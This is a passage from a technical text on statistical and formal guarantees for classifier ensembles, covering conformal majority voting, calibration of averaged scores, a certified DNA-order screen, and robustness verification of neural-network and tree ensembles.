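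Assuming independence is attractive because it requires less test data. If a member catches all 59 randomly drawn hazards in a test, the operator can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is at most 5 per cent. Without that assumption, the operator needs 412 hazards with no combined miss to claim a rate of at most 0.725 per cent for the ensemble with the same confidence.

### Members tested on different populations

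The counting argument adds up the members' misses on the same hazards, so it does not apply when their miss rates come from different populations. Suppose A's 5 per cent miss rate applies to card payments, B's to bank transfers and C's to loan applications. B and C might miss every hazardous card payment, in which case a two-out-of-three vote would miss them all too.

If one flag is enough, the guarantee on missed hazards carries over. A still catches at least 95 per cent of hazardous card payments, B does the same for transfers and C for loans, so the ensemble misses at most 5 per cent of each. The ensemble's false alarm rate has no such limit, because each member might flag every harmless request of the types it was not tested on.

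### Voting on sets of labels

The same arithmetic applies to classifiers that return a set of possible labels. A prediction set has coverage 1 − α if it contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Conformal prediction is a standard way to build such sets around any classifier. The operator holds back some labelled examples and scores how badly each example's true label fits the classifier's output. For a new request, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than a cutoff. For α = 0.05, the operator chooses the cutoff so that about 95 per cent of the held-back examples score at or below it.

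A majority vote keeps each label that appears in more than half of the members' sets. If A returns {high}, B returns {medium, high} and C returns {low, medium}, the merged set is {medium, high}. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024) prove in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* that the merged set has coverage of at least 1 − 2α, regardless of how the members' errors depend on each other.

1. Let φ_k be 1 if member k's set omits the true label and 0 otherwise. The expected value of each φ_k is at most α, so the expected value of their average is at most α too.
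2. The merged set omits the true label only if at least half of the members' sets do, which means that the average is at least ½.
3. Suppose this happens with probability p. Those cases alone contribute at least p/2 to the expected average, so p/2 ≤ α, and p ≤ 2α.

The last step uses Markov's inequality. When the number of members K is odd, a majority needs (K + 1)/2 votes, and the limit falls to 2αK/(K + 1). For three members at 5 per cent, this is again 7.5 per cent. The limit is 5 per cent for merging by union, where one vote is enough, and 15 per cent for merging by intersection, where every vote is needed.

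The bound of 2α may be very pessimistic. Gasparin and Ramdas note that if all the sets are identical, the vote keeps the members' coverage of 1 − α, and if the sets are independent, the chance of an error shrinks exponentially as members are added. An operator who knows nothing about the dependence between the sets can't rely on either result.

Gasparin and Ramdas also improve the vote in several ways, one of which is to go through the members in random order and keep a label only if it has a majority at every stage. This never gives a larger set than the ordinary vote, and the 1 − 2α guarantee still holds. But with only three members, the better limit of 7.5 per cent no longer holds, because a label that one member omits is kept only if that member comes last. If the members' omissions never overlap, 15 per cent of true labels are omitted by one member, and the procedure drops two-thirds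 of those, or 10 per cent of all true labels.

Another version restores the members' own error rate. For each request, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the labels whose share of the votes exceeds that number. The chance of dropping the true label then equals the share of members that omit it, which averages at most α. As with random flagging, two identical requests can get different answers. Gasparin and Ramdas recommend randomized versions for automated pipelines, but not where a person could rerun the procedure until it gives a convenient result.

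When members have different weights and error rates, the combined error rate is at most twice the weighted mean of the members' rates. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and error rates of 2, 5 and 10 per cent, the limit is 9 per cent. The operator must choose the weights before seeing the sets. Giving more weight to whichever member returns the smallest set on a request would invalidate the proof.

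Qin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Data-light Uncertainty Set Merging with Admissibility*, build a merged set to meet a target error rate, using only the members' sets and their stated error rates. Majority voting is a special case of their method. They prove that, in a specific setting, majority voting is admissible among valid rules without randomization, which roughly means that no other such rule always does at least as well and sometimes better. So an operator who has only the sets probably can't improve much on a vote without randomizing or collecting more data.

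### Calibrated members, underconfident ensemble

If a score is calibrated, 70 per cent of the requests scored 0.7 are hazards. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated, unless one forecast has all the weight.

An example with two members, A and B, that have different information shows why. Suppose two warning signs each appear in half of all requests, independently of each other. The chance that a request is a hazard is 0.9 with both signs, 0.5 with one and 0.1 with neither. A uses only the first sign and B only the second. When A's sign is present, the true chance is 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, so A scores the request 0.7, the average. When it is absent, A scores the request 0.3. B does the same with its own sign, and both are calibrated.

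| Signs present | A | B | Average | Actual share of hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The average is underconfident at both ends. When A and B both output 0.7 based on different evidence, the combined evidence is stronger than either score suggests, but an average can't exceed the higher of the two. An operator who uses the average to select requests with at least an 80 per cent chance of being hazards would review none, although a quarter of all requests have a 90 per cent chance.

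Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, describe the ideal solution as combining the members' information instead of their forecasts. Here that would mean using one classifier that sees both signs. They concede that this is rarely possible. Their 2010 paper proposes a practical alternative, passing the average through a fitted curve, which in the example would turn 0.7 into 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.1.

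Averaging can improve calibration when the members are overconfident, because it pulls extreme scores towards the middle. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this helps explain why averages work so well in practice.

### Two weaker kinds of calibration

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, study weaker requirements that only concern averages over a whole dataset. A classifier is globally top-label calibrated if its average score for the label it picks equals its accuracy. They prove that if all members and the ensemble that averages their scores meet this requirement, the ensemble is no more accurate than its members are on average (Proposition 1).

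1. At each input, the ensemble's score for its chosen label is the mean of the members' scores for that label. No member scores that label higher than its own top label.
2. The ensemble's average confidence is therefore at most the mean of the members' average confidences.
3. If everything is calibrated, confidence equals accuracy on both sides, so the same inequality holds for accuracy.

People usually build ensembles to gain accuracy, so the proposition's most useful consequence is that an ensemble more accurate than its calibrated members must be underconfident. Suppose each member is right 80 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 0.80, and the ensemble is right 85 per cent of the time. The ensemble's average confidence is still at most 0.80, so it is too low by at least 0.05.

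The property in Proposition 2, global all-label calibration, does carry over to the ensemble. A classifier has this property if its average score for each class equals that class's actual share. If 10 per cent of requests are hazards and every member's hazard score averages 0.10, then any weighted mean of the members' scores also averages 0.10. In the example with two signs, A, B and their average all have a mean score of 0.5, which is the actual share of hazards. But this guarantee is very weak, since in the first example a classifier that gives every request a hazard score of 0.10 would also have it.

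Wu and Gales tested the theory on CIFAR-100 with four ensembles, each made up of ten networks of the same design. They calibrated each ensemble by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was then 1.56 to 2.19 percentage points. A weighted average of the four ensembles had a gap of 2.24 points, larger than any of theirs, and was typically underconfident. Calibrating the combined score reduced the gap to 1.20 points. The differences are small, but they support the advice to calibrate after combining.

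### Guaranteeing the combined score directly

An operator with fresh labelled data can certify the ensemble's error rate even if the members have no valid guarantees. For prediction sets, Angelopoulos and colleagues take the majority vote, then use the new data to adjust the confidence level that all members use. The merged set has coverage of at least 1 − α instead of 1 − 2α. With n new examples and under mild conditions, the coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the sets are not needlessly large.

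Conformal risk control extends this approach to other kinds of error, including misses. The operator runs the finished ensemble on n hazards that played no part in training, and picks the highest threshold for which

(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 55 hazards and α = 0.05, the threshold is the second-lowest of the 55 scores, so the ensemble misses one of these hazards. If a new hazard comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 56 places in the combined ranking (leaving ties aside). The ensemble misses the new hazard only if its score takes one of the two lowest places, which has a probability of 2/56, or about 3.6 per cent. If the threshold were the third-lowest score, the ensemble would miss two of the 55, and the probability of missing a new hazard would be 3/56, or about 5.4 per cent, which exceeds α.

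This proof doesn't depend on how the members' errors overlap or how the ensemble combines their scores. It relies on exchangeability, meaning the calibration hazards and the new one could swap places without changing the probabilities. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold may do worse. It covers only misses, so if the ensemble can't tell hazards from harmless requests, the procedure meets the guarantee by setting the threshold so low that the ensemble flags nearly everything.

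### A certified screen under distribution shift

*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) applies conformal risk control to suppliers' screening of synthetic DNA orders for hazardous products. The screen combines three signals: the similarity of the ordered sequence to known hazards, a hazard score from a panel of five language models, and the similarity of the order's description to descriptions of known hazards. The signals have non-negative weights, so the combined score is monotone in each one.

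Hasan ran ten rounds of testing using 200 hazards and 400 harmless items. Each round held out one family of hazards for testing and calibrated the threshold on 51 to 58 hazards from other families, with a target miss rate of 5 per cent. The screen missed none of the held-out hazards and wrongly flagged one of 276 harmless items.

The certified ceiling was much higher, between 24 and 49 per cent. A held-out family differs by design from the calibration families, so exchangeability fails and the bound must include the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance is 0.20, an event with a 5 per cent chance under the first distribution can have up to a 25 per cent chance under the second. Hasan's estimates of this distance ranged from 0.19 to 0.44.

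Even this ceiling isn't proved, because Hasan estimated the distance by comparing histograms of scores and notes that the result is not an upper bound. The estimates may be too high or too low. The largest came from the family with the fewest test hazards (five) and the smallest from the family with the most (29). Sampling noise alone could produce that pattern, since small samples from the same distribution can have very different histograms.

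The perfect test results are also weaker evidence than they seem. At 95 per cent confidence, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45 per cent when five out of five hazards are caught, and as high as about 10 per cent when 29 out of 29 are caught. The language models' instructions also named some well-known hazards as examples, so the held-out families were not always new to the models.

Separate tests of the signals show that a guarantee on misses implies little about false alarms. With sequence similarity alone, the procedure met its target only by flagging every harmless item. The language models alone missed nothing and had an average false-alarm rate of 1.75 per cent. The two signals based on descriptions together made no errors of either kind. The full ensemble, which adds sequence similarity to those two, did slightly worse, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent.

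Hasan chose one language model from each of five companies so that their biases would be unlikely to coincide. Research on correlated errors makes that doubtful, but the certificate doesn't require the models' biases to differ. If all five models miss the same kind of hazard, calibration will lower the threshold, provided the calibration set contains hazards of that kind.

Hasan concludes that the main obstacle to stronger certificates is the amount of calibration data. With about 55 hazards, the lowest miss rate the method can certify is 1.77 per cent, because the formula gives 1/(n + 1) for n hazards even when none are missed. Certifying a rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 hazards, which the full database could supply. But more data of the same kind would not reduce the 19 to 44 percentage points that the shift between families added to the bound in these experiments. That gap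 would remain unless the calibration hazards resembled the new ones more closely. The bound also does not cover customers who word an order to get past the screen.

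## When must the ensemble be verified as a whole, and at what cost?

Joint verification can prove properties that the members' separate proofs miss, because it tracks which scores can occur at the same input. Suppose the input is a number x between 0 and 1, and two members give it scores of x and 1 − x. Each score ranges from 0 to 1, so averaging the two intervals shows only that the ensemble's score is between 0 and 1. But the average is always 0.5, because x + (1 − x) = 1. Both intervals are already exact, so to prove this the verifier must account for the fact that both members receive the same x.

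An operator needs a joint proof when the combined property depends on a relation like this one, or when the members' certificates imply nothing about the combined label, as with robustness under a cascade. Otherwise separate proofs are enough and usually take far less computation, as Kumar's tree-by-tree monotonicity check did.

### How much do separate certificates miss?

Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, study ensembles that reject an input unless all members agree on its label. They count such an ensemble as robust at an input if no permitted change to that input makes every member return the same wrong label. This is weaker than local robustness, because an attacker could still cause a rejection.

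If one member is correct and certified at the input, this guarantee holds, because the members cannot all agree on a wrong label. But the guarantee can also hold when no member has a certificate, for example if one member can be fooled only by raising the amount and another only by lowering it. Separate certificates are therefore sound, but they may understate how robust the ensemble is.

To find more of these cases, Jonas and Evans average the members' scores and verify the average as a single network. If every member chose the same wrong label, that label would also have the highest average score. Proving that the correct label always has the highest average therefore rules out a unanimous error.

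At some inputs, the joint test is stricter than separate certificates, although it has been described as less strict. If A always scores the correct label at 0.55 or more, A's certificate alone proves the guarantee. But if B's score for that label can fall to 0.10, the average may drop to 0.325 and the joint test fails. An operator should accept a proof from either the joint test or the separate certificates.

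The main experiment used MNIST digits and allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Each member was trained to resist attacks on only some of the digits, such as the even ones.

| How the members divide the digits | Members | Unanimity, certified % | Average, certified % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd | 2 | 74.7 | 75.9 |
| Two groups of similar digits | 2 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| By remainder after dividing by 5 | 5 | 84.1 | 85.3 |
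| Five groups of similar digits | 5 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| One digit each | 10 | 85.4 | 85.6 |

A single network trained to resist attacks on all digits reached 72.7 per cent, so the best ensemble did almost 13 percentage points better. Joint verification contributed very little of that gain. The unanimity figures appear to rest on separate certificates, and the joint proofs exceed them by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. The rest of the gain probably comes from giving each network an easier task.

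The way Jonas and Evans trained the members also explains why separate certificates did so well. For most images, one member had learned to be robust on that digit, and unanimity requires only one robust member. A majority vote among five members requires three, and separate certificates covered almost no images under that rule. The unanimous ensembles also rejected many unaltered images. The ten-member ensemble gave no answer for 9.7 per cent of them, though its error rate on them was 0.1 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent for the single network.

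### Joining several networks into one

Amir and colleagues verify an ensemble of neural networks by building one larger network from it:

1. A single input layer feeds the same input to every member.
2. The members' layers sit side by side, with no connections between members. Each member's output layer becomes an inner layer of the new network.
3. A final layer has one output per class. With k members, it multiplies each member's score for that class by 1/k and adds up the results.

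The final layer is linear, so existing verifiers can process the new network without modification. To check robustness, the verifier searches the region for an input that gives some other class a score at least as high as the correct one's.

Each member in the MNIST experiment was tiny, with one layer of 30 ReLUs. Every ReLU follows one of two linear formulas, so a single member has up to 2³⁰ combinations of formulas, or about a billion. Five members together have up to 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵. A good verifier can rule out most of these in bulk, but 35 per cent of the queries about the full ensemble still had no answer after 24 hours.

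Verifiers now handle much larger single networks, though even the winner of the 2026 competition timed out on some queries. Ensembles remain harder to verify. In 2025, checks by Kovács and colleagues still ran out of memory on every convolutional design.

A hard vote can't be expressed as a linear final layer, because labels jump from one value to another, but an operator can split the problem into smaller queries. With three members, the correct label can lose its majority only if two members are wrong at the same input, so the operator can check whether it keeps its majority throughout the region with three queries, one for each pair. With five members, the operator needs ten queries, one for each group of three. A cascade is much harder to encode, because the joint model would have to include the certifiers as well as the classifiers.

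### Choosing members that don't err together

Amir and colleagues use verification queries on pairs of networks to choose the members of an ensemble. Two networks have a mutual error near an image if both misclassify the same altered version of it, even if they give different wrong labels. The verifier takes the two networks side by side, without an averaging layer, and searches for such a version.

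Researchers trained ten MNIST networks and split them into two ensembles of five. They checked every pair of networks within each ensemble on 200 images that all ten classified correctly, at six radii, for a total of 12,000 queries per ensemble. Most of these queries took a few seconds, and about 1 per cent timed out.

A network's uniqueness score is the share of its pair queries in which the verifier found no mutual error. At a radius of 0.02, one member of the first ensemble had mutual errors in 93 of 800 queries, for a score of 88.4 per cent. This was the lowest in the ensemble, although it was also the network with the highest ordinary accuracy. A replacement from the other ensemble scored 97.9 per cent alongside the remaining four members.

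Amir and colleagues then verified the old and new ensembles in full on 200 random test images. Replacing a weak member made the ensemble robust on more of them, and a deliberately bad replacement in the second ensemble made it robust on fewer. Ordinary accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points either way. All 200 images used for the selection showed the digit 0, yet the improvement extended to other digits. On Fashion-MNIST, robustness on one type of clothing didn't carry over to other types, so the selection images for that dataset need to cover every type.

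Attacks are a poor substitute for the verifier in this selection. Across 108,000 pair queries on both datasets, the verifier found 49,978 mutual errors, while the best of three attack methods found 27,703.

Pair queries can also certify a majority vote. A vote of five members fails only if at least three are wrong at the same input, and then every pair among those three has a mutual error. The vote is therefore safe throughout the region if every group of three members includes a pair with no mutual error. The queries in these experiments could not certify a vote, because Amir and colleagues saved time by checking only whether each network could switch to its second-choice label, which did not rule out the other eight wrong labels. Their ensembles also averaged scores instead of voting, and one member that is wrong by a large margin can outweigh the others in an average.

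### Certifying the whole ensemble by sampling

Randomized smoothing avoids the exponential search, because it needs only the complete ensemble's labels for many noisy copies of the input. The share of copies with the most common label gives a lower bound p, at a chosen confidence level, on the probability that noise leaves the label unchanged. If p is more than one half, the certified Euclidean radius is

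R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

This formula does not depend on how the ensemble combines its members. In CEAR, Sadig and colleagues apply the method to a weighted average, which gives more weight to networks with higher certified accuracy, and to a geometric median, which is the list of scores with the smallest total distance to the members' lists. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of members. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, they report 33 seconds for one smoothed network and 162 seconds for a weighted average of five.

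In return, the operator gets a probabilistic guarantee. At 95 per cent confidence, each certificate has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the operator could expect up to 500 false certificates among 10,000. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed ensemble. An operator who runs the ensemble once on the original input has no certificate for the result.

Certifying a large radius requires many noisy copies of the input. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.997 at 95 per cent confidence, which certifies a radius of 0.69 with σ = 0.25. Ten times as many copies would increase the radius only to 0.86. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the input harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 reduced the weighted ensemble's accuracy on unattacked inputs from 76 to 47 per cent.

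Sadig and colleagues also tested an earlier method for smoothing a weighted ensemble. At the highest noise level and a radius of 1.0, it was correct and certified on 16 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, about halfway between the scores of the single network and CEAR. About half of CEAR's gain may therefore come from combining networks and the rest from its special training.

### Why one tree is easy and many are hard

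For neural networks, verifying even one member exactly can take exponential time, so it is hard to tell how much difficulty combining them adds. The added difficulty is easier to see with decision trees. Each leaf of a tree covers a box of inputs, defined by a range for each feature. To check whether a tree is robust around an input, a verifier finds every leaf whose box overlaps the region and compares their labels. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that this takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree.

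With several trees, the verifier must determine which combinations of leaves a single input can reach. Suppose an ensemble averages the scores of two trees. The first scores payments of up to €100 at 0.3 and larger ones at 0.8. The second scores payments of up to €200 at 0.8 and larger ones at 0.3.

| Payment | First tree | Second tree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €100 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
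| Over €100 and up to €200 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Over €200 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Two trees with two leaves each have four combinations of leaves, but one is impossible because it would need a payment that is both at most €100 and more than €200. The other three all give an average score of at least 0.55, so every payment is "high risk". Adding up each tree's lowest score can't prove this, because those two scores occur together only in the impossible combination.

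Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani use a similar pair of trees to explain their verifier, VoTE. To check an output range, VoTE first tries the sum of the trees' separate bounds. If that fails, it works through the trees one by one and drops a combination of paths as soon as its conditions contradict each other. The number of combinations still grows quickly, with 2^(d × B) for B full trees of depth d.

In experiments with a collision detector that had six input variables, increasing a random forest from 20 to 25 trees made its robustness check five to seven times slower. With trees of depth 20, the time for 3,000 test cases rose from about 6 to 42 minutes. Training on noisy data made the trees fuller, and checking a forest of the same size then took almost 15 hours.

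Chen and colleagues turn the search into a graph problem. Each leaf that overlaps the region becomes a point, and a line connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points all connected to each other. Every possible combination of leaves is a clique with one leaf from each tree, and the verifier looks for such a clique whose total score changes the label.

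Checking the boxes in pairs is enough because each box is a range on every feature. If every two ranges on a feature overlap, the highest starting point lies below the lowest end point, so all the ranges share a value. Combining the shared values from each feature gives an input that lies in every box. Some other shapes lack this property, such as the three sides of a triangle, which meet in pairs but have no point in common.

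For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the search takes time on the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. With 100 trees, 64 leaves per tree and two features, n^K is about 10¹⁸⁰, but (2Kn)^d is about 160 million, which is manageable. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as features, both are too large to be useful.

Earlier work had proved that the general problem is NP-complete. If an algorithm could solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, then P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but this was still unproved in December 2026, so the hardness of verifying tree ensembles depends on that assumption. The hardness also concerns the worst case. Zhao and colleagues' exact fairness analysis of 50 small trees and Kumar's joint monotonicity proof for 100 trees typically took only minutes.

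An operator can also choose a method between separate and joint verification. Chen and colleagues' approximate method combines trees in small groups, adds up the worst score for each group, and then merges groups to tighten the bound. Every intermediate bound is sound, so the operator can stop at any time. On an MNIST model with 200 trees, the method took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for an exact solver. It certified 78 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.2 per pixel.

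### Trees trained to be easy to verify

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) avoids the hard cases by restricting how trees may overlap. If an attacker can change a feature by at most r, an ensemble is "large-spread" when any two trees that split on the same feature do so at thresholds more than 2r apart. With r = €10, two trees may split on the payment amount at €90 and €115, because no payment is within €10 of both thresholds. Thresholds of €90 and €110 are too close, because a payment of €100 could cross either one.

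In a large-spread ensemble, attacks on different trees have to change different features, so they never interfere with each other. This removes the main reason for joint verification. If the attacker can change every feature by up to r, attacks that work on separate trees also work when combined. An equally weighted vote between two labels is then robust exactly when a majority of the trees are correct and robust. The voting condition therefore identifies every robust ensemble in this setting, although it can miss some in general.

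Other distance measures limit the total change to the input, so attacks on several trees share one budget. Suppose three trees vote equally, and flipping any one tree's vote takes a Euclidean change of 0.20. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can flip any single vote, but flipping two takes √(0.20² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.28, so the ensemble is robust even though none of its trees is. The verifier finds the smallest successful attack on each tree, sorts these attacks by size, and checks whether the smallest ones needed for a majority fit within the budget together. This takes polynomial time for all the standard distance measures.

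Boosted ensembles, such as those trained with XGBoost, add up scores instead of counting votes, which changes how hard they are to verify. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that verification remains easy if the only limit on the attacker is that each feature can change by at most r. Attacks on different trees then don't share a budget, so the verifier can pick the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree and add up the effects in linear time.

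With a shared budget, the attacker has to weigh the size of each change against its effect on the score. Starting with the smallest change is always best in a vote, where every switched tree counts the same, but it can be a mistake in a sum. Suppose the attacker may change the features by a total of 10 and has to raise the score by 9.

| Tree | Change needed | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 |
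| Second | 5 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 5 |

An attacker who starts with the smallest change can attack the first tree and one other, which raises the score by only 8. Attacking the second and third trees instead uses the whole budget and raises the score by 10. A verifier that checked only attacks starting with the smallest change would issue a false certificate.

This is the knapsack problem again. In the label-flipping attacks that Mohgaonkar and colleagues studied, each member could narrow the gap by at most two votes, which kept the table of possibilities small. Scores can take any value, and Calzavara and colleagues prove that verifying large-spread boosted ensembles with a shared budget is NP-hard. They start from another hard problem, deciding whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to exactly G. For each number s, they build a one-split tree that adds s to the score once its own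 feature has risen by slightly less than s. The attacker has a budget of G and needs a score of at least G. The amounts by which the changes fall short of their numbers total less than 1, so the attacker cannot reach a score of G + 1, and an attack exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to G.

The algorithm for these cases fills in a table of the largest possible rise in score for each budget. Its running time grows with the number of steps the budget is divided into. This is harmless if the budget is a small number of features that the attacker may alter, but can become a problem if the budget is a distance measured to many decimal places.

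### The price in accuracy

Ordinary training rarely produces large-spread ensembles, because many trees split on the same important features at nearly the same values. The 2023 method starts with a random forest, selects trees that overlap little, and shifts the thresholds that are still too close. The table gives results for 101 trees with equal votes at the largest changes tested. The two image datasets are reduced to two classes each. REWEMA is a malware dataset, and Webspam is a spam dataset.

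| Data and largest change per feature | Accuracy, ordinary forest, % | Accuracy, large-spread, % | Certified robust accuracy, ordinary forest, % | Certified robust accuracy, large-spread, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.015 | 96 | 92 | 50–52 | 89 |
| MNIST, 0.015 | 99 | 99 | 62–72 | 94 |
| REWEMA, 0.015 | 98 | 88 | 78 | 88 |
| Webspam, 0.0006 | 94 | 85 | 81 | 82 |

The results are given as ranges because the verifier for ordinary forests ran out of time on some inputs. On MNIST, the restriction raised certified robust accuracy by at least 22 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. On Webspam, it lowered accuracy by nine points and raised certified robust accuracy by only one, so the main benefit there is that verification always finishes. Accuracy probably fell more on the two security datasets because the restricted trees made less use of features that the ordinary forests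 relied on.

Verifying large-spread ensembles took far less computation than verifying ordinary forests. The verifier for large-spread ensembles processed the whole MNIST test set in 129 seconds. The verifier for ordinary forests left 190 images unresolved after one minute each, and 166 after ten minutes each.

Boosting seems to reduce the accuracy lost by keeping thresholds apart. The 2024 method modifies the training program LightGBM so that each new tree avoids thresholds too close to those already in use. On three datasets, the large-spread boosted models were at most three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, probably because later trees can make up for the restrictions on earlier ones.

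### Proofs in exact arithmetic, decisions in rounded arithmetic

Rounding can undermine even a complete joint proof, and combining scores adds a rounding step that no member's proof covers. In double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order gives slightly more than 0.6, while adding them in reverse order gives 0.6. An ensemble that flags totals above 0.6 would therefore flag a case with these member scores in the first order but not in the second.

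The verifier and the deployed software therefore have to use the same number format and perform the same steps in the same order. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built VoTE to match the two training libraries they used. It works with 32-bit numbers, and for random forests it adds the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees. They note that another library might use 64-bit numbers or divide each output first. The formulas are mathematically equivalent, but an operator who switched libraries could no longer rely on the proof.

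Rounding is less of a problem for trees than for neural networks. A tree only compares features with stored thresholds, which involves no rounding if the number formats match, so the error arises when the ensemble adds up the scores. By the standard error bound, adding 101 scores between 0 and 1 in 32-bit arithmetic can change their average by at most about 0.000006. If a proof shows that the exact average stays at least 0.0001 above the decision threshold, rounding in the sum cannot change the label. A neural network rounds in every layer, so an operator would also need a bound on each member's accumulated error.

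An equal-weight vote adds no rounding error, because computers add small whole numbers exactly. But each vote depends on a rounded score. If a member's score comes within rounding error of its threshold somewhere in the region, its label there may differ from the certified one, and the vote would then include an unproved label.
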